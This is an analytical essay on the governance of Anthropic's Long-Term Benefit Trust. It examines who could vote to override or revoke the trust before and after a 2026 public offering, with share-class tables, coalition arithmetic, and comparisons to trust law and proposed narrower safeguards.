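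The CMA examined only the first $4 billion of Amazon's investment, and Amazon invested about $14 billion more before the offering. The later notes could in principle have had different terms, but nothing in the prospectus suggests they did.

Holders of non-voting stock can still vote as a class on charter amendments that harm their own class. Cutting the trust's board seats would not harm the non-voting class, so Amazon and Google, which held non-voting stock, would probably not have had a vote on an override.

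Selling non-voting shares could also create votes. Under the structure in Anthropic's registration statement, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If the earlier non-voting preferred stock worked the same way, Amazon could have increased the number of votes by selling its shares, but the buyer would have cast the new votes.

### Who had the votes

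Estimates for everyone else are weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of Anthropic, citing an unnamed person quoted by The Information. Amodei has said that the seven co-founders own roughly equal stakes, which would give them about 14% together. That total is a rounded, anonymous estimate multiplied by seven, so it could easily be a few percentage points off.

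The founders may have controlled more votes than their own shares gave them. The exhibits to the registration statement include two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote shares owned by two charities, as Rijo reported.

There is no good public figure for the employees' stake. Start-ups often measure ownership on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes stock options that employees have not yet used. The CMA used that basis for Google's stake. The certificate's thresholds counted only outstanding shares, so employees' share of the votes may have been smaller than their fully diluted stake.

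Venture investors had votes. Just before the offering, Yasmin Razavi was the preferred stockholders' director, while common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to loops. Razavi's approval also mattered for some issues of new stock, such as new employee option plans. If the board went ahead without it, anti-dilution provisions protected certain existing holders, which would have made it more costly to use such a plan to create votes for one side.

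The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought roughly 8% of Anthropic in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. If the stock carried votes, the sale spread them among several owners and made a coalition slightly harder to assemble.

### The coalition arithmetic

The best available estimates of the override's threshold are the certificate's figures of 75% of voting stock until November 2025 and 85% afterwards. Blocking the override would therefore take just over 25% of voting stock in the first period and just over 15% in the second.

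Investors acting against the founders' wishes would have had to use this single count, since the founders could always block the vote by groups.

The table below uses the mid-2026 estimates, with Amazon at 16%. It assumes that all other stock carries one vote per share. Amazon's and Google's stock has voting rights in the first case but not in the second.

| Holder | Estimated share of the company | Share of votes if all stock votes | Share of votes if Amazon's and Google's stock does not |
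|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| Google | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Seven co-founders | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| Employees and all other investors | 56% | 56% | 80% |

Even if their shares had carried votes, Amazon and Google would together have had only 30% of the vote. They would have needed another 45 percentage points to reach 75%, which is nearly two thirds of the stock everyone else held. Reaching 85% would have taken 55 points, or almost four fifths of that stock.

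Amazon and Google together could have blocked an override under either threshold. Amazon could have blocked one alone at 85%, since its 16% stake was more than the 15% required. Google, with 14%, could not, and its ownership cap would have kept it from ever doing so alone.

Without votes, Amazon's and Google's shares count toward neither the coalition nor the total number of votes. If non-voting stock makes up a fraction n of the company, a voting holder with a fraction h of the company has h ÷ (1 − n) of the votes. Here n is 0.30, so the founders' 14% of the company gives them 0.14 ÷ 0.70, or 20%, of the votes. Every other voting holder's share of the votes is also about 43% larger than its share of the company.

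That increase changes who can stop an override. Suppose all seven founders opposed an override and every other voting holder supported it. If Amazon's and Google's stock carried votes, the supporters would have 86% of the vote, just enough to meet an 85% threshold. Without those votes, they would have 80% and fail. By selling Amazon and Google non-voting stock, Anthropic may have preserved the founders' ability to block an override in the single count.

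At the 85% threshold, the founders could have blocked an override only if at least six of the seven opposed it. Six would have had about 17% of the votes, but five would have had only about 14%. At the 75% threshold, even all seven would have fallen short. However, that threshold applied before November 2025, when their combined stake was probably larger because later funding rounds had not yet diluted it.

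This result depends heavily on the estimate of the founders' stake. If each founder owned 1.5% of the company instead of 2%, together they would have had exactly 15% of the votes, which is not quite enough to block at the 85% threshold. The non-voting Series C shares and the charities' proxies would each raise the founders' share of the votes again.

The conclusion about Amazon and Google, the two investors that AI Lab Watch named, is much less sensitive. Even if their 30% had carried votes, it would have reached a 75% threshold without help only if all other voting stock amounted to no more than 10% of the company. The founders alone probably had more than that, so the two investors could not have supplied the supermajority.

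Other large investors could have contributed to a supermajority. Because Amazon and Google had no votes, the venture firms and institutions that held voting stock had a larger share of the vote, as did the founders. If the estimates in the table are right, these investors would still have needed at least two founders and nearly every employee with votes to reach an 85% threshold.

### Influence without votes

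A company that cannot vote can still pressure those who can vote, or the directors. Both Amazon and Google had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Amazon also had a right to early notice of any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer, but this would not have let it change the trust. The CMA listed the notice right in its summary of the Amazon decision, though it blacked out parts of the rights in the full text.

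The CMA asked whether such rights, together with the supply of computing power and money, gave either company "material influence", the lowest level of control under UK merger law. It covers the ability to affect a company's strategy without a majority of its votes. The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence. Other investors held the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. The agreements did not require Google's consent to Anthropic's decisions, and a review of internal documents found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google on commercial policy.

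The CMA closed its Amazon case because Anthropic's UK turnover was at most £70 million and the two companies did not together meet a test based on 25% of UK supply. It did not find that Amazon lacked influence over Anthropic.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave more attention to the commercial ties. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's two partnerships. FTC staff found that the agreements required AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Contracts and technical barriers could make it harder to change supplier, and the cloud companies could obtain sensitive information, including data on their partners' finances and customers. The study combined or anonymised some of its evidence, so some findings may not apply to Anthropic.

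By 2026 the sums were much larger than those the regulators had examined. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much capacity it used. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might prioritize their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors they had invested in.

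The providers also depend on Anthropic, since one that cut it off would risk losing a very large customer. The CMA thought in 2024 that Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid relying on one company. But having two suppliers helps less if both object to the same decision, and both would have reason to object if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model.

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told the court in the Google antitrust case that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, Thurrott reported. Brown was arguing against a remedy Anthropic opposed, which may explain the strong wording, but his statement is still direct evidence that Anthropic considered the relationship hard to replace.

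Staged funding could affect the trust's directors more directly. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, while Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. Augment Pulse puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, which would leave about $15 billion to come after the $18 billion it had invested. The targets are blacked out in the public exhibits.

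A revenue target could work against the trust even if nobody intended it to. If the trust's directors delayed a model for six months because of a safety problem, and Anthropic missed a target as a result, Google could withhold money under the contract. Google would not need a vote or a threat, and the directors would know the likely cost before they decided. The delay might still be worth it, but it would cost Anthropic more than the lost sales.

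Neither regulator reported that Amazon or Google had used its contracts to influence the trust. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had worked at Google. The CMA's finding is the best available evidence on Google's conduct because CMA staff read internal documents, but it concerned commercial policy and dates from November 2024. By then, the trust had elected only one director and had done little for investors to resist.

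There is also no public evidence that investors caused the trust's delays in electing directors. The trust gained its board majority in April 2026, while Amazon and Google were still large investors and suppliers. But private pressure would be hard to detect from outside, particularly because both companies had a contractual right to raise concerns with management.

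## Who can carry out an override since the 2026 public offering

Until November 2026, the seven co-founders had perhaps a fifth of the votes at Anthropic. Amazon and Google had none, and employees, venture firms and institutions shared the rest. The public offering gave the founders a majority of the general vote through a single new share. If an override has to pass in the general vote, it now needs the founders' support.

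In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted its existing stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders control of most corporate votes. Stockholders who agreed were giving up most of their influence over the three board seats that the trust does not fill, and probably also their part in any override.

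### What each class of stock can vote on

The Class F share has as many votes as it needs to make up 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the amended registration statement of 17 November 2026. If there are 11 billion Class A shares with one vote each, the Class F share has about 11.04 billion votes. Another billion Class A shares would add just over a billion votes to the Class F share, so issuing new stock cannot dilute its voting power.

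The Founder LLC holds this share. Popular AI lists its first members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority of the members decides how the share votes. If there is no majority, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven members will always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six or four could split evenly.

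The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, as founders leave, fewer people can control the same 50.1%. With three members left, two would be a majority.

Those two founders could decide the general vote while owning less than 0.1% of Anthropic between them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Each now owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price.

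| Class | Holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
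| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | No |

Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo. In its October filing, Anthropic said it would create Class F immediately before the offering closed and Class E when it closed. In the November version, it would create both immediately before the closing, so the founders' new votes would not exist even briefly without the employees' class.

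### How many votes the founders have in total

The founders' Class A shares add to the 50.1%. The seven founders own about 240 million each, or about 1.68 billion in total. Lichtenberg reports that the Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about 10% of Anthropic.

Roughly a third of the company is Class N stock. Amazon and Google hold 28% of the company, the fund 5% and other business partners at least 1%. That leaves about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the founders hold around 15%. This gives the founders about 58% of the general vote (50.1% plus 15% of the other 49.9%). The true figure could be a point higher or lower because "about 5%" is rounded.

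The founders' 10% stake is smaller than the 14% that press reports implied before the offering. If their stake was already close to 10% then, they had only about 15% of the votes, roughly the minimum needed to block an override under an 85% threshold. The offering made their doubtful veto secure, at least in the general vote.

The new public stockholders have far less influence. They bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, about 10% of the class and 5% of the general vote. Anthropic issued nearly all of these shares, and existing stockholders sold the other 23.6 million, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement.

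### Amazon, Google and the other business partners

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to Zinner's report of the final prospectus. The stakes fall to about 14.5% and 13.3% if the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy are included.

Google was also one of seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering. The others were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. All the shares they bought were Class N. If Anthropic had sold them Class A stock at the offering price, they would have had nearly 3% of the Class A votes.

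Amazon could not gain votes by moving its Class N shares to a subsidiary, because the shares generally become Class A stock only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google both sold all their shares to such buyers, the buyers would have about 30% of the Class A votes and 15% of the general vote. The founders' portion of the Class A votes would fall from about 15% to 11%, while the Class F share would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

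The Public Benefit Fund could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If it gave all its shares to unaffiliated charities and the shares converted, the charities would have about 7% of the Class A votes.

### Which votes an override needs

The cover page for Anthropic's offering divides stockholder votes into "matters submitted to stockholders generally", where Class F has 50.1% of the vote, and "certain limited matters", where Class E also votes. The page does not place a change to the trust in either category.

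Press descriptions of the founders' power leave room for exceptions, and changing the trust could be one of them. Lichtenberg writes that Class F has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide. The Information described the founders' power as covering most corporate matters, and the Reuters article on KSL describes it as covering certain matters.

Mowshowitz gives the most direct account of who can carry out an override. He concluded from a close reading of the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". His summary does not name a clause or a percentage, but it implies that the founders cannot do it alone and do not need outside investors.

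Employees could contribute to an override either by voting their Class E stock as a separate class or by adding their Class A shares to the founders' votes in a single count. The separate vote is more likely, since employees who own Class A stock can already vote it in the general count without a special class. Excluding the co-founders from Class E also makes more sense if Anthropic wanted the founders to need a second group's consent.

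| Possible rule | What the founders contribute | What the employees contribute | Are other Class A holders needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class E each approve | The Class F share | A Class E vote | No |
| A simple majority of the general vote, plus Class E | The Class F share, which is already a majority | A Class E vote | No |
| A supermajority of the general vote, plus Class E | The Class F share and their Class A shares | A Class E vote and any Class A shares they own | Probably |
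| A supermajority of the general vote alone | The Class F share and their Class A shares | Any Class A shares they own | Probably |

Mowshowitz's conclusion fits the first two rules. It fits the other two only if the employees own enough Class A stock to make up the difference, and no good public figure exists for their holdings. The best-supported answer is therefore that an override needs the Class F share and a vote of the employees' Class E stock. This is an inference from one commentator's summary and the design of the classes. The percentage required of the employees is important, and only the filed documents can confirm it.

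Under such a rule, outside investors would have lost the say they had under the old vote by groups. Those who worried that the trustees might harm their financial interests would have to persuade the founders and employees to act for them.

### How independent the employees' vote is

Employees would be a serious check on the founders if they were willing to refuse consent. They know the company's models and managers better than any outside investor, and many of them presumably joined because of the mission. Class E stock has no economic value, so nobody could buy a large block of it to profit from the trust's removal.

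But the employees work for the founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Managers decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, so an employee who opposed an override might reasonably worry about voting against the chief executive, particularly if the ballot was not secret. A company that issues voting stock to new employees can also change the electorate by hiring.

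Employees also have financial interests, since many are likely to own Class A stock or options in addition to their Class E stock. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model, these employees could lose money much as outside investors would. Their vote would then depend on how much they trusted the directors' judgement about the risk and how much of their own wealth was at stake.

The rule on competitors removes one conflict of interest, because a rival's staff could not vote on Anthropic's trust. It might also discourage some employees from leaving for a competitor, though only those who valued the vote. If people who leave for other reasons can keep their Class E stock, the class will gradually come to include former employees, who have less to fear from management.

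### The vote on one designated director

TechCrunch has described a narrower power for employees, who vote on the trust's choice for one "designated" director if the nominating committee of Anthropic's board declines to approve it. Zinner's chart of the board, drawn from the final prospectus, likewise shows an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats.

Blocking a candidate would leave the trustees in office and the trust agreement unchanged, and the trust could propose somebody else. An override, by contrast, could replace the trustees or take away all four seats.

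Mowshowitz may still have had the vote on the designated director in mind. A founder sits on the nominating committee, so if the committee and the employees both rejected a candidate, founders and employees would have overruled the trust in a limited sense. His one-line summary could describe either this vote or the override. The other sources' wording suggests that these are separate powers, since Anthropic refers to limited "matters" and Popular AI to specified "protections", both in the plural. On present evidence, it is reasonable to treat them as separate and to regard the vote on the director as better documented.

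A veto over one seat could still deprive the trust of its board majority. The trust elects four of seven directors. If the designated seat stayed empty after a refusal, the board would split three to three between the trust's directors and those elected in the general vote. If the new charter kept the chief executive's tie-break, which loops found in the previous certificate, the founders' side could then win ordinary board votes without amending the trust agreement.

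The committee's membership makes this more than a remote possibility. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group elects most of the board. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, as the Reuters article on KSL reported. The employees could then decide whether the trust or the committee prevails. They might protect the trust from the founders in this vote and still support the founders in an override.

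### A worked example for a general vote

The trust agreement may require a supermajority of the general vote, either alone or in addition to the employees' consent. Suppose the threshold is T% and the founders cast the Class F share in favour. They have 50.1 points before anyone else votes, and the Class A stock can supply at most 49.9 more. The fraction of the Class A votes they need is therefore:

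(T − 50.1) ÷ 49.9

At a threshold of 75%, this is 24.9 ÷ 49.9, or about 50%. At 85%, it is 34.9 ÷ 49.9, or about 70%. The thresholds in the table are illustrations, although the certificate did use 75% and 85% before the offering. The third column assumes that the founders have 15% of the Class A votes and cast them in favour.

| Threshold | Class A votes needed | Support needed among other Class A holders | Class A stake that blocks |
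|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 33% | 21% | More than 67% |
| 75% | 50% | 41% | More than 50% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% | More than 30% |
| 90% | 80% | 76% | More than 20% |

At 75%, the founders could carry out an override even if most other Class A holders opposed them. At 85%, they would need nearly two thirds of the others. Buyers in the public offering, with about 10% of the Class A votes, could not block an override at any of these thresholds, even if they all voted together. The buyers of Amazon's and Google's entire stakes would come very close to blocking one at 85%.

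Low turnout could make it harder for the founders to reach the threshold if an unvoted share still has the same effect as a vote against. Many small investors never vote. If a fifth of the other Class A shares went unvoted, the founders would need the support of about 81% of the rest to reach an 85% threshold, and about 51% to reach 75%.

Disagreement among the founders would matter more. If they deadlocked, an override would need 75% or 85% of the Class A votes. An override opposed by a majority of the LLC could get at most 49.9%, so it would fail at any of these thresholds.

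### The charities' shares

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can vote more stock than he owns because the two charities have given him irrevocable proxies. A proxy is an authorisation to vote somebody else's shares. The owner can usually withdraw it, but an irrevocable proxy lasts as long as its terms provide. The charities keep the economic value of the shares he votes for them.

Such proxies matter because the founders have promised to give away most of their equity, and a gift of Class A stock normally transfers its votes too. If all seven founders gave away 80% of their present shares without proxies, their part of the Class A vote would fall from about 15% to 3%. If every recipient signed a proxy for Amodei instead, he would control another 12% of the Class A votes. This is the upper limit for the founders' current shares, since the exhibits contain only two proxies.

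In a general vote, each 1% of the Class A stock that Amodei controls by proxy adds half a percentage point to his side. If the LLC is deadlocked, each 1% adds a full point, because the Class F votes then follow the Class A votes. Amodei holds the proxies personally but needs other founders' agreement to cast the Class F votes, so the charities' votes would strengthen him against the other founders in a dispute.

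The proxies would be of little use in an override that needed only the Class F share and the employees' Class E stock. They would help if an override also needed a supermajority of the general vote, and they could become much more useful after Class F ended.

### When Class F ends

Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A stock will have the whole general vote and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders will be ordinary stockholders with whatever shares they have kept. Amodei may also have the charities' votes, if the proxies are still in effect.

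The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose three-year terms end in different years, according to the Reuters article on KSL. Seven directors would make two groups of two and one group of three. Companies have often used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace every director at one annual meeting. At Anthropic, a buyer with most of the Class A votes would also face a board majority chosen by the trust.

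Staggered terms could also slow the trust down. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust can generally remove the directors it elects. If that right remains unchanged, an override that replaced the trustees could quickly lead to a new board majority. Otherwise, new trustees might have to wait for the existing directors' terms to end.

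Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems right about control of the board, because no other holder would be guaranteed a majority of any kind. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, so a stronger trust would not necessarily give safety more weight.

How the end of Class F affects the override depends on the trust agreement. If the agreement requires the Class F share's consent and names no successor, the override could lapse. If the right passes to the Class A holders, they could in principle rewrite the trust without any founder. A high threshold would be hard to reach among thousands of unconnected investors, but large investment funds might collect enough votes if they agreed that the trust was harming the company.

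### When Class T ends

An override that ended the Class T stock while Class F still existed would benefit the founders more than anyone else. Popular AI points out that the trust and the Founder LLC can now elect every director between them. If the trust's seats passed to the general vote, the founders could elect all seven directors instead of three. Staggered terms would not slow them down, because those terms begin only after Class F has ended.

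| Special stock still in existence | Who elects most of the board |
|---|---|
| Class F and Class T | The trust elects four directors and the founders three |
| Class T only | The trust elects four directors and the Class A holders three |
| Class F only | The founders, if the trust's seats pass to the general vote |
| Neither | The Class A holders, if the trust's seats pass to the general vote |

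The founders therefore have both the most votes and the strongest motive to end the trust. They also designed it, tied their own company to it and kept its board majority in place when they took control of the general vote, so their motive is not evidence that they intend to end it. But if an override needs only founders and employees, the employees are the only people outside the Founder LLC who could refuse.

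## Does the override make the trust revocable?

Broadly defined, a trust is revocable if someone other than the trustees can end or rewrite it. Anthropic's trust meets that definition if the company's founders and employees can carry out an override together, as the best available evidence suggests. Some critics go further and conclude from the override that the trustees never had much power.

### The powerlessness argument

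Stein-Perlman made this case in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in May 2024, when the trust agreement was still secret. His argument has three premises.

1. Stockholders can rewrite or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent.
2. Stockholders who care mainly about profit could gather enough votes to do so.
3. They would do so if the trust blocked something valuable enough, such as the release of a lucrative model.
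4. The trustees therefore govern only while stockholders tolerate their decisions.

Anthropic had conceded in 2023 that stockholders could act without the trustees. Stein-Perlman's claim about the votes had much less support, because Amazon and Google, the investors he had in mind, turned out to have no general voting rights. The claim that stockholders would use an override is a prediction that no dispute has yet tested.

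Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as evidence that the agreement's terms were weak, since he could think of almost no other reason to withhold it. A commenter suggested that the terms might instead protect the trust so well that publishing them would alarm investors, who had recently watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence. Either explanation was possible, so outsiders could infer little from the secrecy.

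Anthropic's staff barely took part in the discussion. One employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance, and the trust agreement became public 29 months later. Another commenter said Anthropic did not allow employees to answer such questions in ways that might look official.

Commenters in the thread disagreed mainly about the word "powerless". One called it a huge overstatement because a body can have real powers even if law and politics limit them. This commenter would call the trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another thought readers should put the chance that the trust is powerless above 10%, but did not define the word.

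Debate over the override included a comparison with the president of the United States, who can veto legislation even though Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. People don't normally call the president powerless because of this. But as one reply pointed out, a veto is of little use to a president whose opponents hold a disciplined two-thirds majority. The comparison suggests that the same formal power can be strong or weak depending on who has the votes, so the existence of an override doesn't settle whether the trust is revocable in practice.

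Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the post, thought that few boards were very effective and that outsiders could rarely tell which, so people should assume a new governance body was mediocre until they saw good evidence otherwise. Somebody replied that a body can be ineffective by design or in practice. The override is part of the Trust's design, and removing it would not fix the problem of trustees who were too busy, knew too little about AI or deferred too readily to the company's managers.

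If some legal scholars are right, the trust could be weak even if nobody could override it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, summarise what they call the standard critique, that people appointed to protect a company's mission give way because the company needs to raise money, keep its business partners and satisfy its founders and employees, many of whom own stock. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom they cite, wrote in 2023 that even creative structures would struggle to tame the profit motive.

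### An override that nobody uses

The override may affect the trust even if stockholders never vote on it. Stein-Perlman noted in passing that the threat alone could stop the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the 2026 paper, expects this to happen but approves of it. He predicted in an interview for Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees would "back off" if investors strongly disliked their plans. He thought they could still push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

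A simple model shows when the threat should matter most. Suppose the trustees are deciding whether to ask their directors to stop a release. If the release stays blocked, they gain a benefit B. If an override follows, they lose both the dispute and the trust's future influence, which is worth L to them. When the probability of an override is p, blocking the release is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B ÷ (B + L)

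Trustees who value the trust's future influence three times as much as the current dispute should act only if the chance of an override is below 25%. If they think a release could cause a catastrophe, and preventing it matters nine times as much to them as the trust's future influence, they should act whenever the chance of an override is below 90%.

The threat of an override should therefore restrain the trustees less in the extreme cases for which Anthropic created the trust than in ordinary disputes. But the trustees may not recognise an extreme case, since evidence that a model is dangerous will often be ambiguous. The riskiest models may also be the most profitable, so stockholders could be most likely to use the override when the trust is most needed.

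The trustees also have leverage, because they could resign and explain why, a possibility Stein-Perlman raised. Safety researchers might leave with them. These departures would do more damage now that Anthropic's stock trades publicly and an override at a stockholders' meeting would require advance notice. The trustees have no equity to lose, so they have less personal reason to back down than directors or managers who own stock.

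So far there is no public evidence that the trustees have held back for fear of an override. They have not publicly confronted the company's stockholders, but they might agree with the company's decisions, or be paying too little attention to object. Their delays in electing directors are also weak evidence, since they could have other causes. Few stockholders would have supported an override just to keep a former technology executive off the board, so the trustees had little reason to fear one.

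Better evidence would come from inside the trust. Minutes or messages might show trustees discussing the risk of an override, or dropping a plan after a voting stockholder objected. Former trustees, including four of the five appointed in 2023, could also describe how they made decisions. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect a company's board minutes if they have a proper purpose, but the trust's minutes may not count as company records.

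Outsiders could also compare the trustees' behaviour before and after the override became harder to use. If fear of the override had been holding them back, they should have become bolder. The certificate's threshold rose in November 2025, and the trust gained its board majority five months later. That fits the theory, but the trust had been slow to fill its seats for years and could have had many other reasons to catch up.

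### The case for a failsafe

Anthropic defends the override on the grounds that few people can correct trustees who choose their own successors. The trustees own no part of the company, so they lose no money if they make an expensive mistake. Fried and Reiter describe people in this position as "answerable to nobody but themselves". A company can't easily use pay to guide them either, because a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity has no clear result to reward.

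Well-meaning trustees could still fail. They might rely on a flawed safety test and keep a harmless model off the market for a year, while less careful companies took Anthropic's customers. They could also deadlock, since the trust currently has four members and a two-to-two split could leave its fifth seat empty. Kahn reported that two of the five seats were open shortly before Stubbs joined in October 2026. Two of the three trustees then in office were enough to choose a new one.

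Capture is a more lasting danger, because a group that won over three of five trustees could appoint like-minded successors indefinitely. It would control the election of most of Anthropic's board without buying a share, and it might break no rule in doing so. A court can deal with trustees who breach their duties, but it has little reason to intervene when they follow the procedures and use poor judgement, so the override may be the only remedy.

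Stein-Perlman accepted part of this. He did not claim that the trust should be as powerful as possible, and he thought other groups might need some power over it in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate. He allowed that such a power might be worth having just to appease investors, but he objected that Anthropic hid the terms.

Another argument for the override is that it may have helped Anthropic raise money. Anthropic argued in 2023 that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps to pay for. Investors who could never remove bad trustees might have paid less for their shares or refused to invest. If Anthropic had then been unable to build the models the trust was meant to oversee, the trust would have been of little use, even if nobody could override it.

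The company also presented the arrangement as provisional. It wrote that it was not ready to hold the trust out as an example to emulate, and the lawyers who drafted the agreement, Morley and colleagues, called it a "modest experiment". The rising threshold was part of the same plan, because a mistake in the design should become less likely as experience accumulates, while letting stockholders undo the trust becomes more harmful as the technology grows more powerful.

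That reasoning is sound, but the timing did not fit it well. The certificate's threshold rose before the trust had a majority on the board, so Anthropic had almost no experience with the arrangement it was making harder to change. The override, as publicly described, also doesn't require any failure by the trustees, which makes it broader than a failsafe needs to be.

The override is a particularly poor defence against Anthropic capturing the Trust. If the company's leaders gained too much influence over the trustees, someone other than those leaders would have to use the override. But the founders now appear to hold a veto over any override, and the employees who would share in that decision are working for the founders.

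### What revocability means in law

In American law, whether a trust is revocable usually depends on the settlor, the person who creates it. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted but Delaware has not, a trust is revocable if the settlor can revoke it without the consent of the trustee or of anyone with an adverse interest. Parents often put a house into such a trust so that it passes to their children without probate. They can take the house back at any time and for any reason. Until they die or lose that power, the trustee owes duties under the Code only to the parents.

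Anthropic's trust resembles a revocable trust in one important way, since the trustees can't veto its end. But the company, which set up the trust, can't revoke it alone. Stockholders have to assemble the votes for an override, and they may disagree with one another. An override would give them influence over who sits on the board, but it wouldn't return any valuable property to them, because Class T stock has no economic rights.

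The trustees' duties in the meantime also differ from those in a revocable trust. A trustee of a family's revocable trust who follows the parents' wishes is doing the job properly, but Anthropic's trustees must serve the trust's purpose, whatever the stockholders would prefer. An Anthropic trustee who dropped a safety objection merely because the founders disliked it could be failing in that duty.

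Delaware law offers some closer comparisons. Its purpose trust statute does not require these trusts to be permanent. A separate statute on trust advisers lets a trust agreement give outsiders the power to direct trustees or veto their decisions. It also recognises "protectors", who may have the power to replace trustees or amend the agreement for certain purposes. Lawyers often include these powers in trusts they still call irrevocable.

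Under the adviser statute, people with such powers must normally use them for the good of the trust, but the trust agreement can free them from that duty. Stockholders might owe a similar duty to the trust's purpose when they vote on the override. If they did, a court could ask whether they had voted to protect the mission or only to raise the share price. But stockholders can generally vote in their own interest, so a court would probably expect clear wording in the trust agreement before imposing such a duty.

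The word "irrevocable" can be misleading too, because an irrevocable trust can evidently change quite often if the right people agree. Meta set up a Delaware non-charitable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions about online content. The trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) has a section headed "Irrevocable Trust", but its title page lists two sets of changes in 2025. An earlier version (Oversight Board, 2023) lists four more between February 2020 and August 2023, and Meta consented to the last of them as settlor.

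Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no way to remove them and "partly insulated" if a supermajority can. By that test, Anthropic's trustees were partly insulated when their paper appeared in May 2026. This term is more precise than "revocable", which could suggest that one person can end the trust at will and that the trustees are there to carry out that person's wishes. "Revocable" is still fair in a narrower sense, because the trustees do not have the final say over whether the trust exists.

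### Narrower safeguards

An override with no conditions is a blunt way to guard against bad trustees. After Anthropic filed its registration statement, Frazier and Tallarita discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). One possibility is to let others intervene only when the trustees have failed in some specific way.

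The agreement could allow stockholders to remove a trustee only for cause, such as dishonesty, incapacity or a serious breach of duty. Unless the trust agreement limits its powers, Delaware's Court of Chancery can already remove a trustee for a breach of trust, for unfitness, or because trustees who cannot cooperate are substantially impairing the trust's administration. The settlor or another trustee can ask it to do so. Misconduct and the worst deadlocks may therefore have a remedy even without an override.

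Removal for cause would not help if trustees made an honest mistake, such as blocking a safe model because they misread the evidence, unless they had also breached a duty. Supporters of a strong trust might accept this, because any rule that let stockholders remove trustees for bad judgement would also let them remove trustees whose decisions were sound but cost them money.

Stockholders could keep the override but have to show a judge that using it served the trust's purpose, which would at least require them to give reasons and evidence. But judges have no special ability to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a case could last longer than the dispute that caused it. A court might do better with a simpler test, such as whether the stockholders had acted mainly to remove an obstacle to a particular product.

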